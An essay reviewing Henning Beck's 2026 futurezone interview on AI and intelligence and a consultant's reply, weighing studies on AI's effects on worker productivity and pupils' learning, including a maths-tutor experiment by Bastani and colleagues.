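On 18 November 2026 Beck opened the Digital Days at the Technical Museum in Vienna with a keynote called "Gehirn vs. KI" ("Brain vs. AI"). Digital X's *Gehirn vs. Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) advertises an earlier talk on the same theme, in which he would explain why a toddler beats every deep-learning algorithm. Before the Vienna keynote, the Austrian technology site futurezone interviewed him and ran the interview under a headline that translates as "AI makes smart people smarter and stupid people stupider".

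*Henning Beck und KI* (Januschewsky, 2026) summarises the interview and replies to it. Januschewsky advises small businesses on AI, so has a commercial interest in the reply's conclusion that firms need more than the right attitude. By this account, Beck uses "smart" and "stupid" to describe how people use AI more than how intelligent they are. Uncritical use makes people easier to manipulate, while critical use helps them understand more. Beck also argues that AI makes intelligent action cheap, and that nobody earns money from what is cheap. Questioning and creativity, he argues, will remain scarce.

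Beck says we have spent 40 years raising people to behave like machines. He recommends deliberately letting yourself be distracted because, in his view, constant concentration makes people uncreative.

Beck is also relaxed about the future. The interview opens with Socrates' story, in Plato's *Phaedrus*, of the Egyptian king Thamus, who warns that writing will make people forgetful because they will rely on external marks. Beck takes the story as support for his view that technology has never led people to think less and has always brought more work and new problems.

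Januschewsky accepts this for society as a whole but not for each person. People who always drive with satellite navigation get worse at finding their way home without it, even though humanity has never been more mobile. Januschewsky mainly objects that writing took over storing information, whereas a language model takes over thinking, including structuring an argument, weighing points and drawing conclusions. This worry is common, and in October 2026 Deutschlandfunk's *Wissenschaftler warnen* (2026) reported researchers' warnings that mental abilities could wither if AI does people's reading and thinking.

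Storage and thinking are harder to separate than Januschewsky suggests. Anyone who does long division on paper is using writing for part of the reasoning, and people who store all their facts elsewhere have less to reason with. Still, the objection rests on a real difference. A textbook can explain why crushed ice melts faster, but pupils have to see for themselves that the same explanation applies to potatoes. A language model can often make that step too, and Beck wants pupils to practise it.

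### Better work and better learning

People can do better work with AI without learning anything. Homework done with a chatbot shows how well the pupil and the chatbot perform together. To find out what the pupil has learned, the teacher has to ask a new question later that the pupil answers without the chatbot.

If "smarter" means working better and faster, the research that Januschewsky cites goes against Beck's headline, because AI helped weaker workers most. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,179 customer support workers who received an AI assistant. The workers resolved 14% more enquiries per hour on average. New and weaker workers improved by 34%, while the most experienced hardly improved. In an experiment by Harvard Business School and Boston Consulting Group with 758 consultants, those who had been below average improved by 43%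 when using GPT-4, and those above average by 17%.

The same experiment also supports Beck's warning about uncritical use. Consultants who used GPT-4 on tasks beyond its abilities gave wrong answers more often than those who worked without it. Current models can do many things that GPT-4 could not, so those tasks may no longer be a problem, but someone still has to notice when a model fails.

Januschewsky concludes that AI makes people's results more alike while their abilities diverge. Two of the studies offered as evidence that abilities diverge are fairly weak. Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly. Those who trusted the AI more reported putting less effort into critical thinking, and those who trusted themselves more reported checking more. This fits Beck's distinction between critical and uncritical use, but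 people's reports of their effort are a poor measure of their ability. At the MIT Media Lab, 54 people wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help, while researchers recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, but this may mean only that they had less to do while writing.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested learning more directly in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. They gave some secondary school pupils an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice and others a tutor version designed to offer hints without giving away answers. Both groups did better during practice than pupils without AI. In a later exam without AI, the pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, while the tutor version largely prevented this harm.

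This is good evidence for Januschewsky's objection, at least for pupils who are still learning a skill. It also supports Beck's comparison of knowledge to a present that should not be too easy to unwrap. The tutor left pupils some of the work that the ordinary chatbot did for them. But preventing harm is a modest achievement for a tutor, and the pupils' large improvement during practice was a poor guide to what they could do alone.

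One experiment in school mathematics can't settle the question for other subjects, ages or tools. In other settings too, a chatbot that explains or sets practice will probably do less harm than one that does the pupil's work, but the difference may well depend on the subject and the pupil.

The mathematics experiment also shows a limit to another of Beck's ideas from the futurezone interview. The writer Dirk von Gehlen had proposed "handgedacht" ("thought by hand") as a seal of quality for human work. Beck prefers "gut gedacht" ("well thought") and doesn't mind whether an idea comes from a person, a machine or both. That standard is sensible for a business plan but bad for homework. A teacher who asks pupils to explain why crushed ice melts quickly doesn't need the explanation, and sets the exercise only for what pupils learn by doing it.

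Critical use also requires knowledge as well as a sceptical attitude. Januschewsky builds software with an AI coding tool and doesn't write the code, but can follow its logic after learning to program on a Commodore 64 in the 1980s. Januschewsky credits that knowledge with making the AI's mistakes visible. This is one person's experience, but it points to a gap in Beck's advice. Even a very sceptical pupil can miss an error in a chatbot's answer about heat and surface area, because noticing it takes some knowledge of the subject.
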